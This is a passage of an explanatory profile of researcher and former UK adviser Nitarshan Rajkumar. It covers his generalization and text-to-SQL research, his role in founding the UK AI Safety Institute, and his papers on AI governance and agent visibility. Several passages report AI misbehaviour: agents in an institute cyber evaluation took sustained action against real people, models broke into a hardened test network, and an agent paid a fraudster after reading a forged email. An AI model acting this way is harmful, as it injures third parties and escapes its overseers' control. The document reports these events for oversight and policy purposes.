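# Nitarshan Rajkumar on the UK AI Safety Institute and frontier AI policy

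## Career and early machine learning research

Nitarshan Rajkumar is a machine learning researcher who went into government. He advised the UK technology secretary and helped to set up the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the UK AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. He later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of rules for companies that make these models.

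Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often focused on dangerous abilities. In a recent evaluation of cyber skills, staff at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, found that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

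When Rajkumar left the civil service, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, gave him much of the credit for the UK's "enormous strides in state capacity in AI", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Both men had worked on the summit, so this is a colleague's praise. State capacity is a government's ability to do a task itself, with its own staff, money, equipment and information. For example, a ministry has more of it if it has the engineers and computers to test a developer's model than if it can only read the developer's own report.

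### From Waterloo to Whitehall

Rajkumar took his first degree at the University of Waterloo in Canada. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile lists his subject as computer science, while his profile at ML@CL, a machine learning group at Cambridge, lists software engineering and computer science. He then worked as a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups. The Cambridge profile also mentions a few years at Airbnb, where he worked on site performance and stopping fraud.

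Rajkumar returned to university for a master's degree in AI at the Université de Montréal, advised by Laurent Charlin, and did research at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. On his page at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, he writes that his work there included testing theoretical bounds on how well neural networks generalize, measuring the capabilities of large language models, and developing reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that needs less data. His GitHub profile has the code for a paper on this last subject from the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

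By April 2022 Rajkumar was a doctoral student at Cambridge, supervised by Ferenc Huszár and David Krueger, with a scholarship from Twitter. In the lab statement he gives his focus as "empirical approaches to understanding how deep learning works, especially at scale". He also mentions an interest in policy for the responsible development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.

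He joined the government soon afterwards. On 5 August 2024 he announced that he had left the civil service after two years, so he probably started around the middle of 2022. The last dated account of his position is the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) contributor page, *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), which listed him on 26 April 2025 as completing his PhD and serving as an EU vice-chair. The Oxford profile adds a visiting fellowship at the initiative. It is undated, but it uses the name AI Security Institute, which the UK government adopted on 14 February 2025, so it must be later than that. Neither page shows what he was doing in 2026.

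### Judging a theory by its worst case

People train a neural network on examples so that it will do well on examples it has not seen. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its risk is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The generalization gap is the risk minus the training error. A network that only memorised its training set would have zero training error and a large gap, but networks large enough to memorise their data often have small gaps. Explaining why is one of the main scientific problems in deep learning.

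Theorists have studied the generalization gap by proving bounds, or upper limits, on how large it can be. Most of these bounds are too loose to be useful as numbers. A guarantee that a network's error rate is below 300 per cent, for example, is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The bounds may still indicate which networks have larger gaps, so researchers take the main quantity in a bound, such as the size of the network's weights, and treat it as a generalization measure, a number that should rise and fall with the gap.

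How would one find out whether a measure does this? Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, a NeurIPS paper with eight authors of whom Rajkumar is the fourth, trained networks in pairs. The two networks in a pair share every setting except one, for instance the number of layers. The measure gives a value C for each network, and each network has a real gap G. If C and G move in the same direction from the first network to the second, the measure has called that pair correctly. The sign-error is the share of pairs it calls wrongly:

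SE = ½ · E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

Here sgn is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the primes mark the second network, and E is the average over repeated runs with different random seeds. A sign-error of 0 means the measure is always right, 0.5 means it is right half the time, and 1 means it is always wrong. Suppose a network with four layers has a gap of 12 points and one with five layers has a gap of 9. A measure that gives 40 for the first and 55 for the second wrongly predicts a rise.

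An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), had averaged scores of this sort over many experimental settings. Dziugaite and colleagues instead used the score from the worst setting. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

| What changes between the two networks | Sign-error of measure A | Sign-error of measure B |
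|---|---|---|
| More training data | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Wider layers | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Two layers to three | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Four layers to five | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.35 |

A does better on average, but it is wrong every time a fifth layer is added, so it cannot be tracking what makes deeper networks generalize. B is mediocre everywhere but never worse than a coin flip. A would be the better choice for betting on randomly chosen pairs, but the aim was to explain generalization, and a theory that claims to cover a range of settings has to hold in all of them.

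They did not ask for a theory that survives every conceivable change, and they used a simple case to show why. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes with a flat boundary, and one can prove a bound on its risk that grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling the vector after training doubles the bound but leaves the boundary, and therefore the risk, unchanged. The vector's length is a by-product of training on that data and does not cause the low risk, but it can still be a decent guide to risk if the weights are left as trained. Researchers therefore have to choose the family of settings a theory should cover, and its worst-case evaluation depends on that choice.

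The group varied network width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, which gave 100 pairs for each comparison. They discarded differences too small to tell from noise. This left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons, because widening networks that were already very large hardly changed the gap. They checked 24 measures in about 1.6 million rankings.

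All 24 measures failed: each had at least one setting in which it got the direction wrong on every seed, a worst-case sign-error of 1. A single unusual setting is enough to produce that score, so the result alone is less damning than it sounds, and the paper used it as a starting point for closer analysis. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some that multiply together the sizes of the layers' weights did not. In certain shallow, narrow networks they rose as the data grew, although more data generally shrinks the gap. Two other researchers had already found this fault through a purpose-built analysis, and the worst-case test detected it automatically. The effect of changing depth was hard to predict with any of the measures. One of the better ones handled a move from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, with nearly all its failures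 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in 90 per cent of settings.

Jiang and colleagues mostly trained their networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and they analysed the two image collections separately. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from these differences rather than from the choice between worst case and average.

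### Turning questions into database queries

Averaging can make a weak measure look strong. In a later paper, Rajkumar encountered the opposite problem when an automatic marker failed answers that a person would have passed. Both papers concern how a test can mislead, and they may have influenced his later work on government testing of AI, though his Cambridge statement mentions his research and his interest in policy without linking them.

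The later paper is about text-to-SQL. Businesses keep much of their data in tables, and SQL is the usual language for getting it out. A text-to-SQL system receives a question in English and a description of the tables, and has to write the query. One question in the tests asks for the city and country of Alton airport. The reference answer is:

```sql
SELECT City, Country FROM airports WHERE AirportName = "Alton"
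```

*Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau, 2022) tested how well Codex could turn questions into database queries, such as one that returns two columns from every row of an airports table in which the name is Alton. Codex was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with further training on computer code. The usual approach then was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of question-and-query pairs, and the researchers wanted to see how well Codex would do without it. Rajkumar ran the fine-tuning experiments and all the experiments without examples in the prompt, analysed the errors and wrote most of the text. Raymond Li ran the experiments with examples, and Dzmitry Bahdanau supervised.

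Their main benchmark was Spider, a collection of over 10,000 questions on about 200 databases. Codex did badly when the prompt contained only the question, without the names of the tables and columns. The prompts that worked included a few rows of real data and the commands that create the tables, which list every column and how the tables connect.

| What the prompt contained | Queries that ran (%) | Queries with the right result (%) |
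|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Tables and columns, as comments | 83.8 | 56.8 |
| Table-creation commands | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| Commands and 1 row per table | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Commands and 3 rows per table | 91.6 | 67.0 |
| Commands and 10 rows per table | 91.2 | 63.3 |

With the best prompt, Codex matched a specialised system that had led the field in December 2020 with 68 per cent. The leader in 2022, a fine-tuned model with an add-on that blocks invalid SQL, scored 79.1 per cent. The largest plain GPT-3 scored 26.3 per cent. A smaller version of Codex came within about a point of the larger one on most prompts, and Rajkumar and colleagues suspected that the larger model's advantage came more from its capacity for longer prompts than from its size.

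A query can return the right result by luck, so they also used a stricter test, which checks whether two queries mean the same thing by running them on many versions of the data. The best Codex score dropped to 55.1 per cent on this test, according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 56.5. Codex failed the test on the airport question because it looked for the airport code ALN instead of the name Alton, which works only when the two are in the same row. The team checked by hand 100 randomly chosen failed queries, all valid SQL, and found that 14 used shortcuts of this type.

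In 31 of the 100 cases, the checker thought Codex's answer was acceptable. Often it had returned a useful extra column or treated ties differently. One question asked for Asian countries with a population larger than that of "any country in Africa". The reference query compares them with the least populous African country, while Codex compared them with the most populous, which is at least as natural a reading. Extrapolating from the sample, such cases make up 11.3 per cent of all Codex's answers, and passing them would raise the strict score from 55.1 to about 66. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it corrects only for wrongly failed answers, since nobody checked the passed ones for mistakes.

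A more basic worry was that Codex's training data might have included the Spider questions and answers, since they were on GitHub and Codex was trained on data from GitHub. When the team prompted it with word-for-word fragments of the answer file, it did not continue them, and it never used the table abbreviations found throughout the reference queries. On a reworded set of questions that was not public on GitHub, its best score was 60.2 per cent, and the prompts and models ranked much as before. This last check is weaker than it looks, because only the questions were reworded and the reference queries stayed the same. The team also did not use Spider's secret test set, because sending it through OpenAI's servers might have leaked it into the training data of later models.

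Li gave Codex a few solved examples in the prompt and tested it on two single-subject collections, GeoQuery, about US geography, and Scholar, about academic papers. He compared it with T5, a smaller model already fine-tuned on Spider, which was trained further on the same examples. On GeoQuery, Codex was ahead even with no examples, possibly because its way of asking for the largest or smallest item happened to match the collection's, and with up to 40 examples it won by a wide margin. On Scholar, T5 led at first, but Codex overtook it at five and ten examples. Codex has the advantage when examples are scarce. With the full training sets of about 500 questions each, T5 reached 85.7 per cent on GeoQuery and 87.2 on Scholar.

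These scores and Codex itself are now out of date. *Enhancing Few-shot Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) continued the work on prompts with Codex, drawing its examples from 7,000 Spider training questions. Spider remained in use as a benchmark after Codex, and *AGENTIQL* (2025) still used it in October 2025 because so many earlier results allow comparison. *Spider 2.0* (2024) introduced a harder successor based on the workflows of real companies. On one version of it, the best of the older text-to-SQL methods got 2.2 per cent right in November 2024. That result is several generations of models old and does not show how well a model of late 2026 can query a company's database.

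## Adviser in the UK government: the AI Safety Institute, the Bletchley summit and public computing

Rajkumar was Senior Policy Adviser to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile. For most of his time in government, the Secretary of State was Michelle Donelan, a Conservative, who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023.

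Civil servants in the British government advise the ministers who make decisions. An adviser in Rajkumar's position could draft proposals, brief Donelan before she met a company, explain what a test could measure and help find people to hire. He could not approve spending, commit the government to an agreement or present a policy to Parliament. There seems to be no public account of his daily work, so it is hard to tell how often Donelan took his advice or which decisions would have been different without him.

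The dates of his service do not quite match. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the government's new AI team, wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that Donelan had recruited Rajkumar and that he had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. That was sixteen months before he left in August 2024, but in his own announcement he gave his service as two years. He probably started before DSIT was created in February 2023, since UKTN reported that he advised the department "and its predecessor". This would be consistent with him starting in 2022 and moving to DSIT when he paused his PhD, though neither account confirms this.

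### From taskforce to institute

The government set up its Foundation Model Taskforce at about the time Rajkumar arrived at DSIT. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials modelled the team on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He asked them why they had signed a statement that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the Taskforce test new models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", a phrase officials had negotiated without settling what it meant.

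Hogarth became chair that month, reporting to both Sunak and Donelan. In his progress report of 7 September, he announced a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an advisory board that included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yarin Gal was to be research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger, one of Rajkumar's PhD supervisors, was helping to plan the research. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's private office, had joined to run the team.

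The report also contains the best-known description of Rajkumar's position. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had over 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth wrote that if this was the "metric for state capacity in frontier AI", that capacity had grown by an order of magnitude.

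The measure leaves out much of what makes up state capacity. It adds up years of experience, so one person with ten years scores the same as five people with two years each, though five people can run more tests. A part-time professor may count as much as a full-time engineer. Almost any hiring looks dramatic from a starting point of one person. The measure also covers only staff, not computers or access to models, and it doesn't compare the institute with the companies, which were hiring too. As late as May 2026, Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night.

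The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the same time. Donelan presented the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), to Parliament that month.

### Testing by agreement

Before 2023 the companies that built frontier models did most of the safety testing on them, and they had a commercial reason to release the models whatever the tests found. Hogarth's report called for a neutral third party, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". The Taskforce therefore employed researchers who could run the tests themselves, and brought in outside groups such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help.

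No law required the companies to cooperate. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run a model on their own machines and examine its internal workings. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for the same. Officials then found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

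Testing on a company's own computers created another difficulty, because staff who could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. AISI and the companies agreed that the companies would not log AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and that AISI would not type classified information into the models. Its testers used substitutes instead. For example, a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus can probably do the same for a dangerous one.

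Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November 2023 that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). If the public will use a chatbot, testing through a chatbot is the minimum. If a company plans to let customers fine-tune the model, the testers should fine-tune it too, and if it plans to release the whole model for download, they need the whole model. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses internally for months and never offers to the public.

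### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

Clifford told the committee that in the summer the organisers would have been satisfied just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He then listed four results that were more substantial, including the plan for two further summits, which would keep AI safety on the agenda.

All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration. Clifford described it as the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and what its risks are. It covers catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, as well as harm to existing social processes. Clifford acknowledged that the text had to stay fairly general.

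The testing agreement was narrower. Nine leading developers of language models agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia that governments would test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said testing by companies was not enough because private firms don't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He added that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and that competition would make such a delay much harder to accept.

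China took no part in this agreement. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement and said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, which he called "two separate universes". That description was reasonable in 2023, but it fits poorly now that anyone can download strong Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The countries also commissioned a scientific report on the state of AI, with Bengio as chair and independent experts whom the governments would nominate. The organisers took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a common account of climate science. China supported the report, which was to be ready for the next summit, in South Korea.

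UKTN calls Rajkumar "a leading figure" behind the summit, and Clifford, who was in a position to know, praised his work in general terms. Accounts of the summit do not attribute any line of these texts to him.

### Public computing

Hogarth also wanted government researchers to have the same computing resources as they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. At first they relied on a data science team in Downing Street. The longer-term plan was the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers across the country. Rajkumar listed it among the things he had spent his two years creating. He "co-created" the wider supercomputing programme according to his Oxford profile, and "helped establish" it according to his Singapore Conference on AI biography.

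The resource began with two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. According to the University of Cambridge, Dawn has more than a thousand high-end Intel graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Isambard-AI is larger, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. It cost around £225 million, according to the blog Zigzag Digital Associates (2025).

In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved an £800 million exascale supercomputer (one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second) at the University of Edinburgh and dropped £500 million that the Conservatives had promised to the AI Research Resource. Today in the Markets reported that Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, insisted he did "not cut anything", because the previous government had never budgeted for the Edinburgh machine. If he was right, Rajkumar and his colleagues had won a promise from ministers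 but no money to pay for it. Rajkumar left the same month, but did not link his departure to the decision in his announcement.

Labour soon returned to the idea. In 2025 Kyle announced up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, due in 2027. In June 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, announced another machine, also costing £750 million, which should join Isambard-AI in the AI Research Resource in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. AISI has priority access to the public machines. The programme Rajkumar worked on has therefore continued under a new government, although most of the new capacity is still to come.

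### Who founded the institute?

In his announcement, Rajkumar called his time in government "an honour and a privilege" and wrote that there was "lots left to do". Hogarth replied that he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". The rest of Hogarth's reply repeats, nearly word for word, a sentence from his 2023 progress report about an "earnest, incredibly hardworking technical expert", so the two amount to one testimonial. The report is the better evidence because Hogarth wrote it while the work was going on. He also wrote there that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" on frontier AI safety, but he didn't name any of them.

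Both of Rajkumar's biographies say that he "co-founded" the institute. Several other people could also be called co-founders. Sunak got the companies' agreement and turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, and Donelan answered for it in Parliament. Hogarth chaired it from June 2023 and recruited its first large group of researchers. Ilott ran it day to day, and his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, calls him "a founding Director". Leung played "a leading role" in establishing it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Clifford's post covered only the summit and ended the week after it, but he was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board.

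Henry de Zoete probably has the strongest claim among the advisers to a founding role in AISI. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* says he was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the British approach to AI, including organising the summit and setting up AISI. This is also a biography, and people usually supply or approve their own, but UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also says he played a key role in founding AISI.

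It is fair to call Rajkumar a "co-founder" if the term means one of a small group who built the institute. He was at DSIT before Hogarth and was its only frontier AI specialist when Hogarth arrived. Hogarth, the chair, publicly credited him at the time. The term would be misleading if it suggested that he led the project or had the power to create a public body. It is not known whether any part of the design was his idea.

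### Independence, priorities and access

The institute's founders had close ties to the technology industry. Hogarth was a technology investor, Clifford ran an investment firm that backs start-ups, and many of the researchers came from AI companies. The Taskforce replied that every appointment would follow DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, with the usual restrictions on jobs taken after leaving. Such rules can deal with an official's shares or next employer, but they do less about the institute's dependence on the companies, since a tester who needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. TIME found that officials preferred keeping the companies friendly to antagonising them and losing access.

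Another objection was that the summit gave too much attention to catastrophe and too little to harms that AI was already causing. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, pressed Clifford on whether biased AI was a safety problem. Clifford said it was, and that the summit had included sessions on bias, discrimination and misinformation. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. The institute later moved further towards security, which gave people who wanted more work on bias reason to be disappointed. Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) describes its focus as serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

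Events have supported the focus on cyber-attacks. In November 2026 an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

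Voluntary access is the most serious weakness. Donelan defended it as faster than legislation, telling MPs in a UK Parliament transcript that passing a law takes about a year and "We did not really have a year". By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. These early results partly support her argument, because a law would probably not have passed in time for the first of these models.

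But the institute often kept its results private, along with any changes companies made in response, so outsiders could not judge whether the tests had made a model safer. It also could not certify that a model was safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies. He also said AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, which was "hard to avoid" in "a purely voluntary regime".

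Donelan's argument explains why the government started without a law, but not why there was still none three years later. Before the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and the EU has since imposed some. At the end of November 2026, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by AISI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

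### The institute in late 2026

In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Months later, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its department. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce", a different body from the one Hogarth chaired, to direct the government's overall AI strategy.

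De Zoete became director in August 2026, and Hogarth is still chair. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. It tests models before and after release, advises the British and allied governments, and researches ways to make models safer. Its subjects include cyber misuse, whether models behave as their developers intend, how people can control models that do not, and how AI might manipulate its users.

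AISI's own testing has also gone wrong. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. Staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

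On 29 November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, wrote to Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times reported that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Two days later AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a practice network for attackers) so far. Many ranges contain a deliberate weakness for the attacker to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none and had reviewed the network's security as a company would. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke in. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of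 the public could get them to do. Clifford's minimum for voluntary access in 2023 was the public version of a model, and this test shows that access can now go further.

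## Papers and statements on what governments need to oversee AI

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off because OpenAI agreed and the institute had staff who could run the test. A government that lacks the staff or the agreement has to rely on what the developer tells it. Rajkumar has co-written several academic papers on how officials and others could check developers' claims themselves. Three came out in 2024 while he was at DSIT, but they list him as a Cambridge researcher, so they are not statements of government policy.

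The broadest of them, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), appeared in July 2024, a month before he left. It lists problems that engineers and scientists would have to solve before governments could carry out many of their plans for AI. The paper defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that help people to govern AI, which excludes work that directly makes a model safer. For example, the definition covers a way for a regulator to check that a chatbot's filter is switched on, but not a better filter.

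Rajkumar is listed 21st among the paper's 33 authors, and it is unclear which parts, if any, he drafted. According to a note on the first page, authors other than the two leads, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, do not necessarily endorse the whole paper.

Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for technical work. It can show where action is needed, for example when someone who follows progress in AI video warns officials about deepfakes. It can help officials judge their options, such as whether to set rules for developers in advance or penalise them after something goes wrong. It can also provide the means of enforcement, since a law that requires outside audits achieves little if auditors have no reliable way to test a model.

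Lawmakers have sometimes required things that existing tools could not do. The EU's AI Act has requirements for detecting AI-generated media that Reuel and colleagues considered "currently unrealizable", because people can remove or fake the hidden marks in such content, especially in text.

### The grid

The catalogue is a grid of problems. Each row is a capacity, something people need to be able to do, and each column is a target, the part of an AI system they do it to. The table gives one or two problems from each cell.

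| | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or unlicensed material | Tell AI training from other computing | Test models and agents reliably | Measure effects on users and society |
| Access | Let outsiders study private datasets | Provide public computers | Let outsiders study closed models | Share user logs without exposing users |
| Verification | Confirm what data a model learned from | Confirm where chips are and what they ran | Confirm a model's claimed properties | Confirm that the audited model is the one in use |
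| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a model |

Two further capacities apply to every column: turning broad aims into technical requirements and keeping track of the industry as a whole.

Assessment means finding out something about a model, such as what data it was trained on, while verification means checking whether what the developer says about it is true.

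The group first searched two academic databases for work on "technical" AI governance and found no matching titles or abstracts. Five experts then criticised a draft of the grid, and more than 30 researchers and practitioners helped to revise it. The search shows that the label was new, but the paper cites hundreds of earlier studies, so much of the work it describes already existed.

### Checking a claim about training compute

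Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 8.3 × 10^24 operations. This is just below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that its strictest rules for models apply. The developer got the figure from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model for 60 days on 4,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed. The total is 8.3 × 10^24 operations. If the run really lasted 80 days, the total was 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. The regulator therefore needs evidence of which chips the developer used and for how long.

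Some of the information governments need to oversee AI could come from the cloud companies that rent out chips. These companies already hold high-level data on their customers' activity and might be able to recognise a training run from how the processors are working. A developer trying to hide a run could add misleading activity or split the run among several accounts and companies.

The chips could also provide evidence. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that can sign a statement of which program ran there. It can also produce a hash, a short code calculated from the data, which lets the developer later prove what it ran without handing over the data. Reuel and colleagues found that existing hardware lacked the firmware for this, and that the extra computing might be prohibitive at the scale of a large training run.

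Yonadav Shavit proposed another method in 2023. The developer saves hashes of the model's weights at intervals during training, with a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors then use a neutral computing cluster to check that this training would have produced those weights. Training involves some randomness, so a rerun may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. Nobody had yet found an efficient way to check such records for the largest models, and it is hard to build a neutral cluster that rivals would trust.

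A record of this kind can show that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. To rule out the extra 20 days, the regulator would have to account for all the developer's chips. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, exporters had no way of knowing where a chip was or who owned it after it left the country. One proposed remedy is to time signals between the chip and trusted servers, because a distant chip can't return a signal as quickly as a near one.

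Proof-of-learning is of limited use for detecting whether a developer has under-reported its computing. A developer can use it to show that it did the computing needed to train a model, which might settle a dispute over who owns a stolen one. But a regulator who suspects under-reporting needs to know the most computing the developer could have used. Researchers have also found ways to forge the proofs with little computing.

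Governments could also misuse these methods to watch people who use powerful chips legitimately. The authors suggest designs in which the chip's owner chooses to send evidence and the regulator cannot monitor or control the chip remotely.

### The authors' own warning

Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying only on technical fixes for problems that are often about values. Such fixes can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems. Many of the tools in the catalogue are speculative, and the group does not claim they are feasible. Solving every problem on the list would not mean having "*solved* AI governance", since some questions, such as how the countries affected by AI get a say in international decisions, are not mainly technical. The aims can also conflict, because giving outsiders more access to a model makes it harder to keep secure.

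These limits are fair for a catalogue, but the grid doesn't help a ministry that can afford only one project choose between checking chips and improving evaluations. The accompanying policy brief is more definite about institutions, recommending that bodies such as AISI do their own research on technical governance as well as test models.

### Access to computers and models

The cell on access to compute covers public machines such as those in the AI Research Resource, on which Rajkumar worked in government. One study found that most academics did not see computing power as their main constraint, but others found that a shortage of it kept academics out of frontier research. Reuel and colleagues thought that the success of public machines depended mainly on money, but buying chips would not be enough. Common machine learning software can lose more than 40 per cent of its key functions on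 hardware it was not designed for. Operators also have to share out computing time fairly and detect misuse without prying into users' work.

The neighbouring cell concerns access to models. Outsiders who can only query a model may reach misleading conclusions because they cannot see what causes a failure. Giving them more access makes the model easier to steal or copy. One possible compromise is an encrypted arrangement that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights.

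### Papers on AI agents

Testing before release cannot show every way people will later use a model, particularly when it acts for them. Rajkumar had been writing about this since February 2023. He co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), and is among the 11 of its 22 authors credited with major contributions to the writing. Alan Chan, then at Mila, was also the lead author of the later papers on agents.

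The group treated agency as a matter of degree and named four traits that increase it. A system has more agency if people give it a goal without specifying the method, if it affects the world without a human in between, if it acts as though pursuing a measurable objective, and if it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Someone using a search engine for a literature review has to choose and read the papers, but would only need to give a more agentic system the topic. The harms may be slow and spread across society. For example, a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States. Chan and colleagues argued that people remain responsible for what such systems do.

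They also criticised Britain for regulating only the uses of AI and called the development of agentic systems "effectively unregulated". Rajkumar was probably already a civil servant by then. A month later, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a public data trust for the material developers use to train models. In a data trust, people or their representatives decide how others may use their data.

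In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues considered three ways to find out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. The first is an identifier, a tag that shows that an agent is involved and may show which one. The second is real-time monitoring, which automatically checks what an agent is doing as it does it. The third is an activity log, which records an agent's inputs and outputs. Rajkumar is eighth of the twelve authors.

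Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder's invoice for £4,800. The agent reads a forged email with new bank details and sends the money to a fraudster.

| Measure | What happens | What an investigator learns | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The payment request carries a tag naming the agent and the company that runs it | An agent made the payment, and this company can say more | Why the money went to the wrong account |
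| Real-time monitoring | The company's software flags a large payment to a new account and asks the user to approve it | Whether a warning appeared and how the user responded, if the company kept a record | Where the new bank details came from |
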